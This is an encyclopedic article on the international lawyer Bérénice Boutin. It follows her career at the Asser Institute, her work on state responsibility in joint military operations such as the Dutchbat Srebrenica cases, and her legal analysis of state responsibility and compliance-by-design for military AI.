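# Bérénice Boutin: from shared responsibility in international law to military AI

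## Education, posts and funding: what the record shows

Bérénice Boutin is a senior researcher in international law at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague. She studies international responsibility, the legal consequences for a state or international organisation that breaches international law. She wrote her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam on who is responsible for wrongs committed in joint military operations. Since 2018 she has also written about military AI, which includes any use of AI by armed forces, from weapons to surveillance, planning and decision support. She went on to lead DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence), a project with funding from NWO, the Dutch Research Council.

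None of her published biographies explains why a specialist in state responsibility took up AI. Her writing suggests the link is control. In the abstract of her thesis, *The role of control in allocating international responsibility in collaborative military operations* (2015), Boutin described operations in which several states and organisations each hold some elements of military control, so that it is often unclear who is responsible for what. Software that recommends targets divides control in a similar way among the people who build it, buy it and act on its output. In an interview with the Asser Institute (2019), she named accountability as a central issue of AI and insisted that systems meant to assist decision-makers should "not in reality substitute for human decisions and actions". She also noted, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*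 (2023), that responsibility for AI had become a central question but few scholars had focused on the responsibility of states.

### What it means for a state to be responsible

The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but courts often cite them, and many of their provisions count as customary law. The Articles set out when a breach of an international duty makes a state responsible and what the state then owes. The duties themselves, such as those on how to treat prisoners or whom an army may attack, come from other rules, for instance international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

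A state is internationally responsible when an act or failure to act that international law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only where the obligation requires it. The state must stop the breach if it is still going on and make full reparation, usually by restoring the earlier situation or paying compensation. State responsibility is separate from the criminal liability of individuals, whom the International Criminal Court tries, though one unlawful killing can give rise to both.

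A state can act only through people. Attribution of conduct is the legal step of treating what a person or body did, or failed to do, as an act of the state. The act of a soldier on duty is clearly the state's, even if the soldier disobeyed orders. The conduct of private persons counts as the state's only in limited situations, such as when the state directed or controlled it. Attribution becomes difficult when a state lends its soldiers to a United Nations force and they answer to two chains of command. Boutin's early work is about these soldiers.

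### The Asser Institute and the University of Amsterdam

The Asser Institute opened in 1965 as an inter-university centre for international and European law. It is named after Tobias Asser, a Dutch jurist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It had 53 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. It conducts research and runs professional courses and a publishing house, T.M.C. Asser Press.

The Asser Institute is legally an independent foundation, not a department of the University of Amsterdam, though the two are close. Under a ten-year cooperation framework that took effect in 2020, the institute aligns its multi-year research planning with the university's strategy, and the university has committed to keeping the institute's annual funding at its current level for the coming years. Asser researchers also teach and supervise at the university, so Boutin appears in two directories. The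 University of Amsterdam's *Dr. B.L. (Berenice) Boutin* places her under both the law faculty and the institute, gives the institute's street address in The Hague, and lists no outside positions.

### Degrees and first posts

Boutin took a master's degree in law at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2008 and another at the University of Amsterdam in 2010. The dates come from *Dr Berenice Boutin* (2019), a speaker's biography from the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age (I4ADA). The University of Amsterdam awarded her a doctorate on 22 October 2015 for a 291-page thesis supervised by André Nollkaemper. She wrote it within SHARES, a research project on the responsibility of several states or organisations for one harmful outcome. Her posts on the SHARES page *Blogposts by Bérénice Boutin* start in November 2011, and her first article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* came out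 in 2012.

The Asser Institute's *Dr Berenice Boutin*, the fullest account of her career, gives dates for two posts that followed her doctorate. From 2015 to 2018 she was a research fellow at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. From 2016 to 2019 she was managing editor of the *Netherlands Yearbook of International Law*, which Asser's press publishes.

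None of these biographies gives the date she joined Asser. ICCT's *Bérénice Boutin* describes her as an ICCT fellow and an Asser researcher at the same time, so she was there by 2018 at the latest. Her editorship makes 2016 or earlier more likely, since the yearbook is an Asser publication and its present managing editor, Taylor Woodcock, is also an Asser researcher. In late 2019 the I4ADA biography and Asser's own interview still listed her as "researcher", but by the time Asser advertised a course for February 2022 she had become "senior researcher".

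### Counter-terrorism and armed drones

Boutin held a fellowship at ICCT alongside her job at Asser, and the two institutions were linked. Asser had founded ICCT with the Clingendael Institute and Leiden University, according to *Asser Institute, a protagonist in advancing international law for achieving sustainable peace*, an article on the city of The Hague's website. ICCT has since become independent.

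Boutin worked there on three legal problems. The first was the laws that governments adopted in response to foreign fighters (people who left home to join armed groups abroad) and how those laws affected human rights. The second was the use of force against terrorist groups on the territory of a state that has not consented to it. The third was state responsibility for armed drone strikes, particularly whether a state is complicit when it helps another state carry out a strike, for example by providing intelligence or an airbase.

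In 2016 Boutin published "Administrative Measures in Counter-Terrorism and the Protection of Human Rights" in the journal *Security and Human Rights*. It is about restrictions that authorities can impose on a suspect without a criminal conviction. The same year, she wrote an ICCT report with Christophe Paulussen and Jessica Dorsey, *Towards a European Position on the Use of Armed Drones?*, which took a human rights approach. After 2016 the titles in her publication list no longer mention counter-terrorism, but they still mention complicity. Her 2018 and 2020 articles on military partners are again about what a state owes when someone else commits the wrong, so the drone work looks more like a continuation of her doctoral subject than a break from it.

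### 2018: technology enters the list

Boutin's first titles on AI appear in 2018. That year she wrote a position paper on AI and international law with Haye Hazenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven for a programme on responsible innovation at Delft University of Technology. That October she published *Technologies for International Law & International Law for Technologies* on the blog of the Groningen Journal of International Law.

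In part of the post, Boutin suggested that AI could help international law by searching data for patterns that amount to violations, or to a risk of them. Her examples were PAWS, a machine-learning system that predicts where poachers may strike in large wild areas, and Sentry, which Hala Systems built to predict air strikes in Syria so that civilians could take shelter. She also mentioned a challenge on using AI and blockchain against land grabbing, which Asser had proposed for a hackathon that November. These examples do not start from weapons, and their hopefulness might surprise a reader who knows only her later work.

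Her grants moved towards military technology. The University of Amsterdam lists three, without amounts: one in 2018 from the Gerda Henkel Stiftung, a German foundation, for research on autonomous military technologies and state responsibility; the NWO grant for DILEMA in 2019; and an Early Career Partnership from KNAW, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, in 2020. She also continued to work on shared responsibility. In 2020 she wrote a set of guiding principles on the subject with five co-authors, and in 2021 she published with Nataša Nedeski on Dutch and Belgian court cases about peacekeepers.

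### The research strand

The Asser Institute groups its researchers into "strands". Boutin's profile names her as coordinator of the strand on disruptive technologies in peace and security, a role she already held when Asser advertised its February 2022 course. Her biographies do not record which strand, if any, she belonged to before. According to the institute's *Annual report 2024*, Asser cut its strands from four to three in March 2024 and kept this one.

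A technology is "disruptive" here if it can upset international security or international law. The Asser Institute's research strand *Regulation in the public interest* lists military AI, data-driven warfare and biochemical weapons, along with conventional weapons and dual-use goods such as small arms, drones and cyber-surveillance tools. Research follows two lines. In the first, researchers ask how law and ethics can shape a technology. They identify which values are at stake and where these conflict, then try to translate them into requirements for a system. According to the strand's description, people disagree about values, so the researchers also have to question whether "shared public values" exist and who gets to define them.

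The second line runs from technology to law. It covers whether new weapons need new rules or lawyers can stretch the existing ones, and how states come to agree, or fail to agree, on what an old rule means in a new setting. Boutin's work on responsibility fits best here, since she tests rules from 2001 against machines that their drafters did not have in mind. DILEMA belongs largely to the first line. Three other projects have shared the strand with it: I2RAMP, Magdalena Pacholska's study of international responsibility for military AI; the ELSA Lab Defence, a public-private project on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in defence; and a hub for arms control law.

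### The Academy on AI and International Law

Boutin also coordinates a short course, the Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law, later called the Winter/Spring Academy. The first edition, in February 2019, brought more than 25 participants and 20 speakers to The Hague, according to the Asser Institute's *Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law* (2019). Its topics ranged from human control over autonomous military technologies to whether an AI system could have legal personality, according to the institute's *2019 winter academy artificial intelligence and international law*. Boutin was one of the speakers.

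She explained the design in the 2019 interview, when she was leading the second edition. Some participants came from computer science and others from law or policy, so the opening sessions taught the lawyers how AI works, and later lectures taught the computer scientists the basics of law. She also argued in the interview for regulating early. She reasoned that people choose which technology to develop and how, so policymakers needed to "catch up and take ownership of the topic". At the time, she worried mostly about civilian problems, namely algorithms whose results nobody can explain and biased decisions in welfare, health and policing.

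The Asser Institute's *Artificial intelligence and international law* (2022) contains the full programme for the fourth edition, which ran online over five days in February 2022. A regular place cost €895 and a student place €495. The first day covered the philosophy of technology and included a technical introduction with a demonstration. The following days covered human rights, current challenges, armed conflict and governance. Boutin gave two lectures. One was a case study of AI in the public sector and strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change a policy as well as win a claim. The other, "State Responsibility in Relation to AI", immediately followed Marta Bo's lecture on individual criminal responsibility.

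By 2025 the course had become shorter and narrower. Asser ran that year's AI Spring Academy with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute over two days in May. It covered only military technology, including autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which give human decision-makers analysis or recommendations.

### How far to trust the biographies

Nearly all of this information comes from short institutional biographies. These are good evidence for posts, titles and dates but poor evidence for influence, since employers and conference hosts have reason to present a researcher well. The University of Amsterdam's profile repeats much of Asser's almost word for word, so agreement between the two adds little. The thesis is better documented, because the university's repository records it separately.

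The profiles are also out of date. In August 2026 the Asser Institute's profile still presented Boutin as DILEMA's project leader and as co-supervisor of two current PhD candidates, Taylor Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska. The institute's *Dr Berenice Boutin* had carried the same text in December 2025, although Klonowska had finished her PhD project at the institute in August 2025. In November 2026 the institute's *Who builds the war machine* (2026) introduced Woodcock as a doctor and dated DILEMA's funding programme to 2020–2024. "Currently" in Boutin's profile therefore refers to some earlier year, and the coordinating roles listed in the same paragraphs may be just as old.

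Other Asser documents do little to settle whether Boutin has changed posts. The institute's annual report for 2025 does not mention her. Its pages on the technology strand list Bo, Jonathan Kwik and Carl Emilio Lewis as the Asser researchers. Bo and Woodcock represented the institute in United Nations talks on military AI, according to an account it gave in July 2026. An annual report covers only a selection of the year's work, so her absence is weak evidence of a change. Neither her Asser profile nor her university profile gives a newer post, so senior researcher at Asser remains her latest known position.

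## Case law and doctrine: responsibility in joint military operations

Boutin wrote her thesis in the SHARES project, which studied cases where several states, or a state and the United Nations, together cause one harm and each can blame the others. The Articles on State Responsibility work best when one state wrongs another, and offer much less guidance in such cases. André Nollkaemper obtained a European Research Council grant of €2.1 million for the project in 2010, and it ran until the end of 2015.

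The SHARES Project's *What Responsibility for States Participating to a Lesser Extent* (2011), a blog post on the NATO operation in Libya, discusses a typical example. The Netherlands had forbidden its planes to bomb ground targets, but they could still provide surveillance, intelligence and refuelling. The post gives several legal grounds on which civilian victims of another member's unlawful bombing could claim against the Netherlands, and finds the help that the Dutch planes gave the most convincing.

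Boutin used the same blog to comment on new rulings, often within days. In May 2014 she wrote about Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan whom British soldiers in a NATO-led force had held without charge from April to July 2010. The British High Court had just found the United Kingdom responsible for his continued detention. Other commentators discussed the human rights side of the ruling, while Boutin examined whether the detention was a British act, given that the soldiers belonged to an international force.

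### The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica

Her main example was Srebrenica. The UN Security Council declared this besieged Bosnian enclave a safe area in 1993, and a Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers, Dutchbat, took charge of it in March 1994. On 11 July 1995 the Bosnian Serb Army under Ratko Mladić captured the town. Dutchbat retreated to its compound in nearby Potočari. Between 20,000 and 25,000 people also fled to Potočari, and about 5,000 of them got inside the compound. The Dutch government and the UN agreed to withdraw the battalion and evacuate the refugees, and Mladić took over the evacuation. By 13 July Dutchbat had several indications that his troops were killing or abusing the able-bodied men, but it still sent the last families out of the compound.

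Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter, could leave with Dutchbat because the UN employed him. Dutchbat made his mother and brother leave the compound. His father also had permission to leave with Dutchbat but chose to go with his wife and son, and Mladić's troops killed all three. Rizo Mustafić, an electrician for Dutchbat, had asked to stay, but Dutchbat ordered him to leave, and Mladić's troops killed him too.

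The relatives sued the Netherlands. The UN has immunity from lawsuits, so a national court was one of the few places where they could seek compensation. But they had to show that soldiers in a UN force had acted for the Dutch state.

Article 7 of the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, which the International Law Commission completed in 2011, applies when a state places troops at an organisation's disposal. The troops' conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. The wording leaves open how much control is enough and whether the state can also be responsible.

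### Effective control and the power to prevent

The District Court in The Hague rejected the claims in 2008. It applied the UN's reading of the test, under which a state has effective control of its peacekeepers only if it gives them direct orders that conflict with the UN's. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in July 2011. The judges asked whether the UN or the state had ordered the conduct and, if neither had, whether either had the power to prevent it.

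The judges found considerable Dutch involvement. The UN force commander and two senior Dutch officers had jointly decided on the evacuation. Dutchbat had received instructions through several channels, including calls from the Dutch defence minister. One instruction was not to cooperate in treating the men separately. Dutchbat's commander believed that he was now under joint UN and Dutch command. The judges concluded that Dutchbat would have obeyed if the Dutch government had ordered it to keep these men in the compound.

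Boutin (2012), in *Responsibility of the Netherlands for the Acts of Dutchbat*, welcomed the ruling. She argued that deciding whether the state had the power to prevent the conduct means deciding whether the state caused it through the control it exercised, though the judges had not spelled this out. The International Law Commission's articles do not mention causation as part of attribution, but she thought courts could not avoid it where nobody had ordered the act.

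She was more critical of how the judges combined two legal systems. They used international law to decide whose act the eviction was and Bosnian tort law to decide whether it was wrongful. Boutin thought this approach was defensible but that the court had not justified it well. The judges had said Bosnian law gave no specific answer on attribution, but later cited a Bosnian rule on an employer's liability for its staff. The mixture also limits the ruling's value as a precedent, because the Netherlands' liability rested on Bosnian law rather than on a breach of international law.

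Boutin's step from "could have prevented" to "caused" is open to challenge. Many people, including UN commanders, could have prevented the eviction, and we do not normally say that someone caused an act just because they could have stopped it. We usually also require that they had a duty to step in. She answered that the test applies only to states that actually exercised control over their troops. This is convincing for July 1995, when Dutch officials were giving instructions about the evacuation, but less so for a government that leaves its soldiers entirely to the UN even though it could have called them at any time. That government might be responsible under the court's wording, but probably not under Boutin's explanation.

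SHARES was also close to this litigation. Nollkaemper disclosed in an article on the ruling that he had given legal advice to the relatives' lawyers, and in the same article he thanked Boutin for comments. These connections matter to anyone who counts the Amsterdam articles as independent support for the outcome, though they do not weaken Boutin's reasoning.

### From three deaths to 350

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the appeal judgments on 6 September 2013. It accepted that the state and the UN could both have effective control over the same conduct but, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, left open whether the UN actually had such control. *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, highlighted the court's definition of effective control as "factual control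 over specific conduct". The post traced that phrase to the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which concerned rebels supported by the United States. The test is demanding and hard to reconcile with a reading that counts power a state never used as effective control.

In 2012 Boutin suggested that relatives of other refugees whom Dutchbat forced out on 13 July could also win in court. The association Mothers of Srebrenica did so on 16 July 2014, when the District Court held the Netherlands liable for the deaths of about 300 men. The court limited Dutch responsibility to people inside the compound and to the period starting late in the afternoon of 13 July, when Dutchbat knew that men were being killed after leaving.

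Boutin (2014) called the decision sound in *The Dutch Court ruling against the Netherlands over Srebrenica*, an article for a general audience. She argued that it would not make states responsible whenever their peacekeepers followed UN orders, because in this case control had shifted back to the Netherlands once the withdrawal began. She expected an appeal but thought the ruling carried fairly strong weight because it followed the Supreme Court.

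She was right about liability but not about its extent. In 2017 the Court of Appeal cut the compensation to 30 per cent of the relatives' loss, its estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if Dutchbat had acted lawfully. The Supreme Court reduced this to 10 per cent in 2019, by which time the courts put the number of men at 350.

The 2017 court also dropped the power-to-prevent test and returned to the traditional approach, which starts from the presumption that peacekeepers act for the UN. It still concluded that the eviction was an act of the Netherlands, so the result Boutin had explained through causation could be reached without it.

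A Belgian court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mukeshimana-Ngulinzira and Others v. Belgium and Others*. On 11 April 1994, Hutu extremists killed about two thousand people at a school in Rwanda after Belgian peacekeepers had left it. The Brussels Court of Appeal ruled on 8 June 2018 that the decision to leave was the UN's alone, and the survivors received nothing from Belgium.

Boutin and Nataša Nedeski compared the two cases in *The Continuing Saga of State Responsibility for the Conduct of Peacekeeping Forces* (2021). They looked closely at the withdrawal period, when control may pass from one commander to another, and at the problem of attributing a failure to act. According to the Asser Institute's *Srebrenica and Rwanda genocides* (2020), they concluded that both courts had erred in identifying and interpreting the test. They also wanted the UN to set up its own way of compensating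 victims.

The comparison shows the limits of reasoning from cases. A lawyer can show that one reading fits the text and the earlier rulings better than another, and can point out where a judge contradicts himself. It is harder to prove that two appeal courts are both wrong about a disputed test, because no higher court has settled its meaning for everyone. International judges are unlikely to settle it soon. *Unravelling a paradox of shared responsibility* notes that international courts rarely apply even the better-established rules in this area, such as those on attributing one act to two parties.

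### Causal control

In her thesis, *The role of control in allocating international responsibility in collaborative military operations*, Boutin developed the causal idea into a general account. She started from the fact that no participant in a joint operation has all the control, and argued that different forms of control can cause different kinds of harm. In her account, a state or organisation is responsible when its use of a form of control, or its failure to use it, was a cause of the wrong. She called this causal control, which can be direct or indirect and can make more than one participant responsible.

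Her article *Attribution of Conduct in International Military Operations* (2017) applied this to effective control, which she now defined as control that is causally proximate to the conduct, that is, close enough to it in the chain of causes. She distinguished three forms of military control:

- **Operational control** is the direction of troops in the field, which states usually transfer to the UN or NATO. If a commander chooses a target and the air strike kills a disproportionate number of civilians, operational control is the closest cause.
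- **Organic control** is what the sending state keeps: recruitment, training and discipline. Sexual abuse by peacekeepers is an example. No field commander orders it, but a state that never punishes its soldiers may help cause it.
- **Strategic control** is control over the aims and broad course of an operation. The decision to give up Srebrenica and withdraw, which senior officers took away from the compound, is an example.

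This approach is attractive because it places responsibility on whoever could have done something about the particular harm. The UN cannot court-martial a Dutch soldier, so if only operational control counts, the one government able to discipline him escapes responsibility for what he did.

But orthodox lawyers can reasonably reply that Article 7 requires control over the specific conduct, and that training a battalion does not give a state control over what one of its members does a year later. They can still hold the sending state responsible for its own failure to train or punish, without treating the abuse itself as the state's act.

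The word "cause" also presents a difficulty. International law prescribes no single test of causation, as Boutin and her co-authors later acknowledged in their guiding principles. Poor training is a distant cause of many things, so the scheme must rely mostly on the word "proximate" to determine which causes count, and judges could disagree about that word as easily as they have about "effective". I think the scheme is more useful for finding the possible responsible parties than for choosing among them.

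### The Guiding Principles

After SHARES ended, Boutin and five colleagues spent three years turning its findings into fifteen rules with commentary. They presented the rules to diplomats and legal advisers at the UN on 1 November 2019 and published the final text in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020). The Principles are not binding. The drafters described them as interpretations of existing law and chose not to mark where they restated a rule and where they developed one, so a judge who wants to rely on a principle has to check its support in the commentary.

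Shared responsibility arises when two or more states or organisations contribute, through one or more wrongful acts, to an "indivisible injury", a harm that no factual test of causation can divide among them. Sometimes they commit a single act together, as when soldiers from two armies jointly operate a tank that unlawfully kills a civilian. More often each commits a separate wrongful act, as when one state hands over a prisoner and another tortures him.

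Three of the rules go noticeably further than the existing texts or settle a disputed point in them:

- Principle 6 covers a state that helps another commit a wrong. It is enough that the helper should have known the circumstances. The International Law Commission's commentary requires intent to facilitate the wrong, which the drafters thought too hard to prove where governments act in secret. A state that shares intelligence with a partner known for unlawful drone killings could not plead ignorance.
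- Principle 7 covers states that pursue an agreed goal together when one of them commits a wrong along the way. The 2001 Articles have no such rule.
- Principle 10 requires each responsible party to make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. Under Principle 12, whoever pays can then recover from the others.

The University of Amsterdam's *Presentation of the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility* (2019) explains that victims benefit because they can claim compensation for all the damage from one party without proving how much of it each party caused.

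In the Srebrenica case, the Dutch courts held the Netherlands liable for 30 and then 10 per cent of the damages by applying a domestic doctrine on risk that, according to Nollkaemper and colleagues, has no equivalent in international law. Under the Principles, however, the deaths could count as an indivisible injury to which the Netherlands and probably the UN contributed. The Netherlands would then owe full compensation and could seek a share from the UN. Its lawyers would presumably argue that taking away a one-in-ten chance of survival was a negligible contribution.

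The European Journal of International Law (2020) printed five responses to the Principles. In *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), Lorenzo Gasbarri criticised Principle 3, on single wrongful acts, and complained that the drafters had made the subject more complex than it already was. Murray (2021), in *Liability In Solidum in the Law of International Responsibility*, examined how much the Principles rely on analogies with domestic law. Commentators generally warn against importing domestic ideas such as joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. Principle 10 comes close to importing this one. Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticised the project from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law, a school concerned with how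 that law serves powerful states. Federica Paddeu wrote about defences, and Vladyslav Lanovoy asked in his title whether the drafters had done "Too Much or Too Little".

Murray's concern seems the most serious in practice. A domestic court can make one wrongdoer pay and then force the others to contribute, but a state that has paid everyone's share has no comparable court to turn to, least of all against the UN. Principle 12 may therefore be of little use to it. Boutin had already written in 2012 that joint and several liability would be difficult to implement in international law.

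### Duties towards military partners

Attribution is of limited use when a partner's soldiers commit the wrong under the partner's command. A state may still have broken a duty of its own by helping them or by failing to react. This is derived responsibility, and Boutin wrote two articles about it. The first was *Responsibility in Connection with the Conduct of Military Partners* (2017, but dated 2018 in the Guiding Principles). In the second, published in 2020, Boutin discussed how a state's various duties connected to the conduct of others fit together, and proposed a framework of "mutual compliance" among partners.

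Several parts of international law contain such duties. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must respect the rules of war and also "ensure respect" for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as sometimes requiring a state to opt out of a joint operation that it expects to violate the Conventions. Other rules restrict arms transfers and the handover of detainees to a state that may abuse them. Attribution usually comes up after someone has died. Considering these duties together raises the legal question earlier, because the duty to ensure respect applies while governments are still choosing partners and planning operations. Boutin later used the same approach for AI.

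The extent of the duty is disputed. The United States denies that the Geneva Conventions legally oblige it to take steps to ensure that every party to a conflict, including those that are not its partners, respects them. A close reading of the Conventions can clarify this disagreement, but a government may still reject the wider duty.

*Closer to home* (2021), a study of partnered operations in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, credits Boutin's 2020 article with first proposing to study such operations through obligations connected to the conduct of others, and cites her earlier article as a comprehensive analysis of the legal framework. The study then examines how the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Germany and Italy put these obligations into domestic law and policy, a subject her articles had largely left to others.

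One of its examples is the Leahy Law, which bars American assistance to foreign units that abuse human rights. The US government vetted 530,000 units under it between 2011 and 2013, but finding out how many abuses this prevented would take evidence from the field. So would testing Boutin's 2012 claim that states would be more careful if they were held responsible for their peacekeepers.

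## Legal analysis: when a state answers for military AI

Boutin began writing about AI while she and her colleagues were still drafting the Guiding Principles, and she again asked whose conduct counts as the act of a state. Her 2018 position paper with Haye Hazenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven, *Artificial Intelligence and International Law*, gave one reason to ask this about AI. She later cited it for the point that holding states responsible takes account of the structural forces behind AI, while a case against one soldier or programmer would not.

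In May 2018 the Gerda Henkel Stiftung awarded Boutin funding for eighteen months of research, from June 2018 to December 2019. The Asser Institute's *Asser Researcher Receives Funding for a Project on Autonomous Military Technologies* (2018) states that she would study how autonomous technology affects the idea that a state acts through human beings, and then work out what this means for policy.

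Boutin's views were still open in October 2018, when she set out two models of responsibility for states and companies in a blog post. Under a negligence model, they answer for harm if they did not take enough care to build legal and ethical norms into a technology. Under strict liability, they answer for harm however careful they were, because the activity is inherently dangerous. She also left room for AI systems to have legal personality and wrote that a machine's responsibility could exist alongside that of people and states. By 2022 she was arguing against that idea.

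In her next article, *Shared Responsibility for Cyber Operations* (2019), Boutin looked for other states that a victim of a cyber attack could hold responsible, since it is often hard to find out who carried it out. Some states act jointly. According to press reports, the United States and Israel developed the Stuxnet malware together to attack Iran's nuclear facilities at Natanz, and on her analysis each would owe full reparation. Other states only help, for instance by sharing code or lending facilities, which can be easier to trace than the hack itself. A state may also fail to stop others from using networks on its territory. Boutin conceded that a merely negligent state should rarely pay for all the damage, but thought that one which knew of an attack and did nothing might have to.

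### Advice to the Dutch government

On 17 March 2021 Boutin spoke at an expert meeting of two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. They were updating their 2015 advice on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The CAVV also commissioned a briefing paper from her.

Much of the debate was about meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real control over the use of force. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Boutin (2021) argued that diplomats and scholars focused too much on the soldier at the controls. That soldier has very little time, cannot check a recommendation that software has drawn from millions of data points, and tends to trust the machine too much, a habit known as automation bias. Developers, buyers and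 commanders have more room for judgement, because they can design, test or reject a system before anyone uses it.

She was cautious about using criminal law. An operator without real control may lack the intent that a war crime requires. A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to break the law could be liable, but she thought prosecuting programmers for anything less would probably be scapegoating. She considered strict liability well suited to technical accidents but noted that states would need a new treaty to impose it on themselves. Her general advice was to enforce existing law first and write guidance on how to apply it.

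*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the AIV and CAVV in December 2021, has much in common with her paper. The two bodies wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, and saw the main task as making existing rules more specific. Their passage on strict liability is worded so much like hers that they very likely drew on it. But they went further on treaties, urging the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons through a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They were also less hesitant than Boutin to list developers among the people who could be criminally responsible.

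### Looking for the human act

Boutin's main article on the subject is *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. The Asser Institute released it as a working paper in September 2022. The *Leiden Journal of International Law* published it online that November and in print in March 2023.

Boutin thought many lawyers settled the question of attribution too quickly. They reason that the armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever soldiers do on duty is the state's act, with or without AI. But the drafters of the Articles on State Responsibility had only human conduct in mind. On her reading, a state can be responsible for a harm only if it originates in something a person did or failed to do, so a lawyer first has to identify that act or omission.

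Her second, more controversial step was to argue that this human act must also have caused the breach or contributed to it. If an operator had no real influence on what the machine did, there is arguably no conduct by the operator to attribute, even though the operator was on duty at the console. This requirement is close to the causal control of her thesis, except that a machine now comes between the person and the harm. She applied it to four scenarios.

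In the first case, the operator has real control. Boutin's example is a soldier who uses object recognition as a visual aid while also watching the scene directly. The soldier's own acts and omissions contribute to the outcome and are the basis for attribution.

In the second case, a system runs by itself once someone has switched it on. An air defence system in automatic mode, for example, detects incoming threats and fires at them. The operator may be able to abort, but has only moments to do so and little idea of what is happening outside. Boutin therefore focused on the people who decided to deploy the system and who set the limits within which it can fire. They may be officers or politicians, and the state is responsible for the actions of both.

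Decision support, her third scenario, is the hardest of the existing cases. Software combines data from many sensors and suggests targets, and an operator accepts or rejects them. The state's responsibility can rest on the operator's conduct if the operator is able to judge the suggestions. If approval has become a formality, Boutin considered it more convincing to rely on the decision to adopt and deploy the system, because the people who made that decision could ask about the system's limits and risks beforehand. She did not say how much control an operator must lose before responsibility rests on that earlier decision. A court would probably want to know how long operators had for each target, what they saw on the screen and how often they rejected a suggestion.

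The fourth scenario is a future AI that acts as an independent agent beyond human control. Boutin thought the link to any human act might be too weak to attribute the AI's conduct to the state. A lawyer could still argue that the AI was an agent of the state, acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers people and groups who act in that way. Under Article 7, the state would be responsible even if the AI exceeded its instructions.

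Treating software as an agent would solve the attribution problem, but Boutin disliked this solution because it suggests that software has a will of its own and supports the case for giving it moral agency or legal personality, which she considered highly debatable. She preferred to insist on keeping people in their role. That is a reasonable aim for policy, but it gives a court no guidance if a state fields such a system anyway.

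Magdalena Pacholska, also at the Asser Institute, proposed in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation, it might be fairer to treat these weapons like state organs, a solution that Boutin resisted. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), reports that Paola Gaeta relies on the original decision to deploy, even for fully autonomous systems. This answer may be simpler. It extends Boutin's second scenario to her fourth and avoids any claim about the nature of the machine.

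### Does causation belong here?

Gupta also criticised Boutin directly, calling her reliance on causation a fundamental error because the International Law Commission had expressly declined to base attribution on factual causation. He added that she absolves the state in the fourth scenario. This is unfair, because she set out the Article 8 argument as a way to hold the state responsible.

His main and stronger objection is that a soldier who approves a target after a four-second glance has still acted on duty. Under the usual rule, that approval is an act of the state, and no one has to measure how much it influenced the outcome. Boutin reaches the same result less directly, through the commander who chose the system.

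The difference matters most when the soldier and the commander serve different states. Suppose a coalition commander from one state introduces a targeting system and an officer from another approves its suggestions. Under the usual rule, the approval is an act of the officer's state. On Boutin's reasoning, that state could argue that its officer had no real control and that the commander's decision is what counts. She would probably answer that the officer's government also made a choice when it let its personnel use the system. Still, her approach gives that government a defence it would not have under the usual rule.

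### Compliance-by-design

The second part of her article avoids most of this difficulty. When a ministry develops or buys an AI system, its decision is plainly an act of the state. A state can also breach international law without causing damage. Boutin concluded that, even before military AI is used in a war, a state can be responsible for how it builds or acquires it.

She called the duty compliance-by-design. Engineers and ethicists already had methods for building values into technology from the start, and she applied the same idea to binding law. Boutin drew the duty from three existing sources:

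- The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, includes training troops and preventing violations in advance. She read it as also requiring states to design and train algorithms in line with humanitarian law, and to refrain from adopting technology that cannot comply.
- Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argued that "means or method" can include AI that is not itself a weapon, such as targeting software.
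- Human rights law requires states to take active steps to protect people within their jurisdiction. It also applies to technology that companies first develop for civilian use.

She admitted that programmers may be unable to turn some rules into code. One is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a rule cannot be coded, the state must stop the project or change it so that people are involved enough to apply the rule themselves. A state that carries on after tests have shown that the system cannot comply has already failed in its duty of care.

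The same duty applies when a state buys a system. A ministry cannot use commercial secrecy or the product's complexity as an excuse, and must ask the supplier for information and test the system itself. Boutin expected this to involve risk assessment, audits, certification and monitoring after deployment, but she left the technical methods to further research with other disciplines.

Existing law seems to support the minimum duties well. These are to review a new weapon and not to field one that the state knows cannot be used lawfully. The positive duty to embed legal norms in the design is more her interpretation. Article 36 requires a state to reach a conclusion about a weapon, but does not specify how engineers should build it. It also binds only the parties to the Protocol, which the United States and Israel have not joined.

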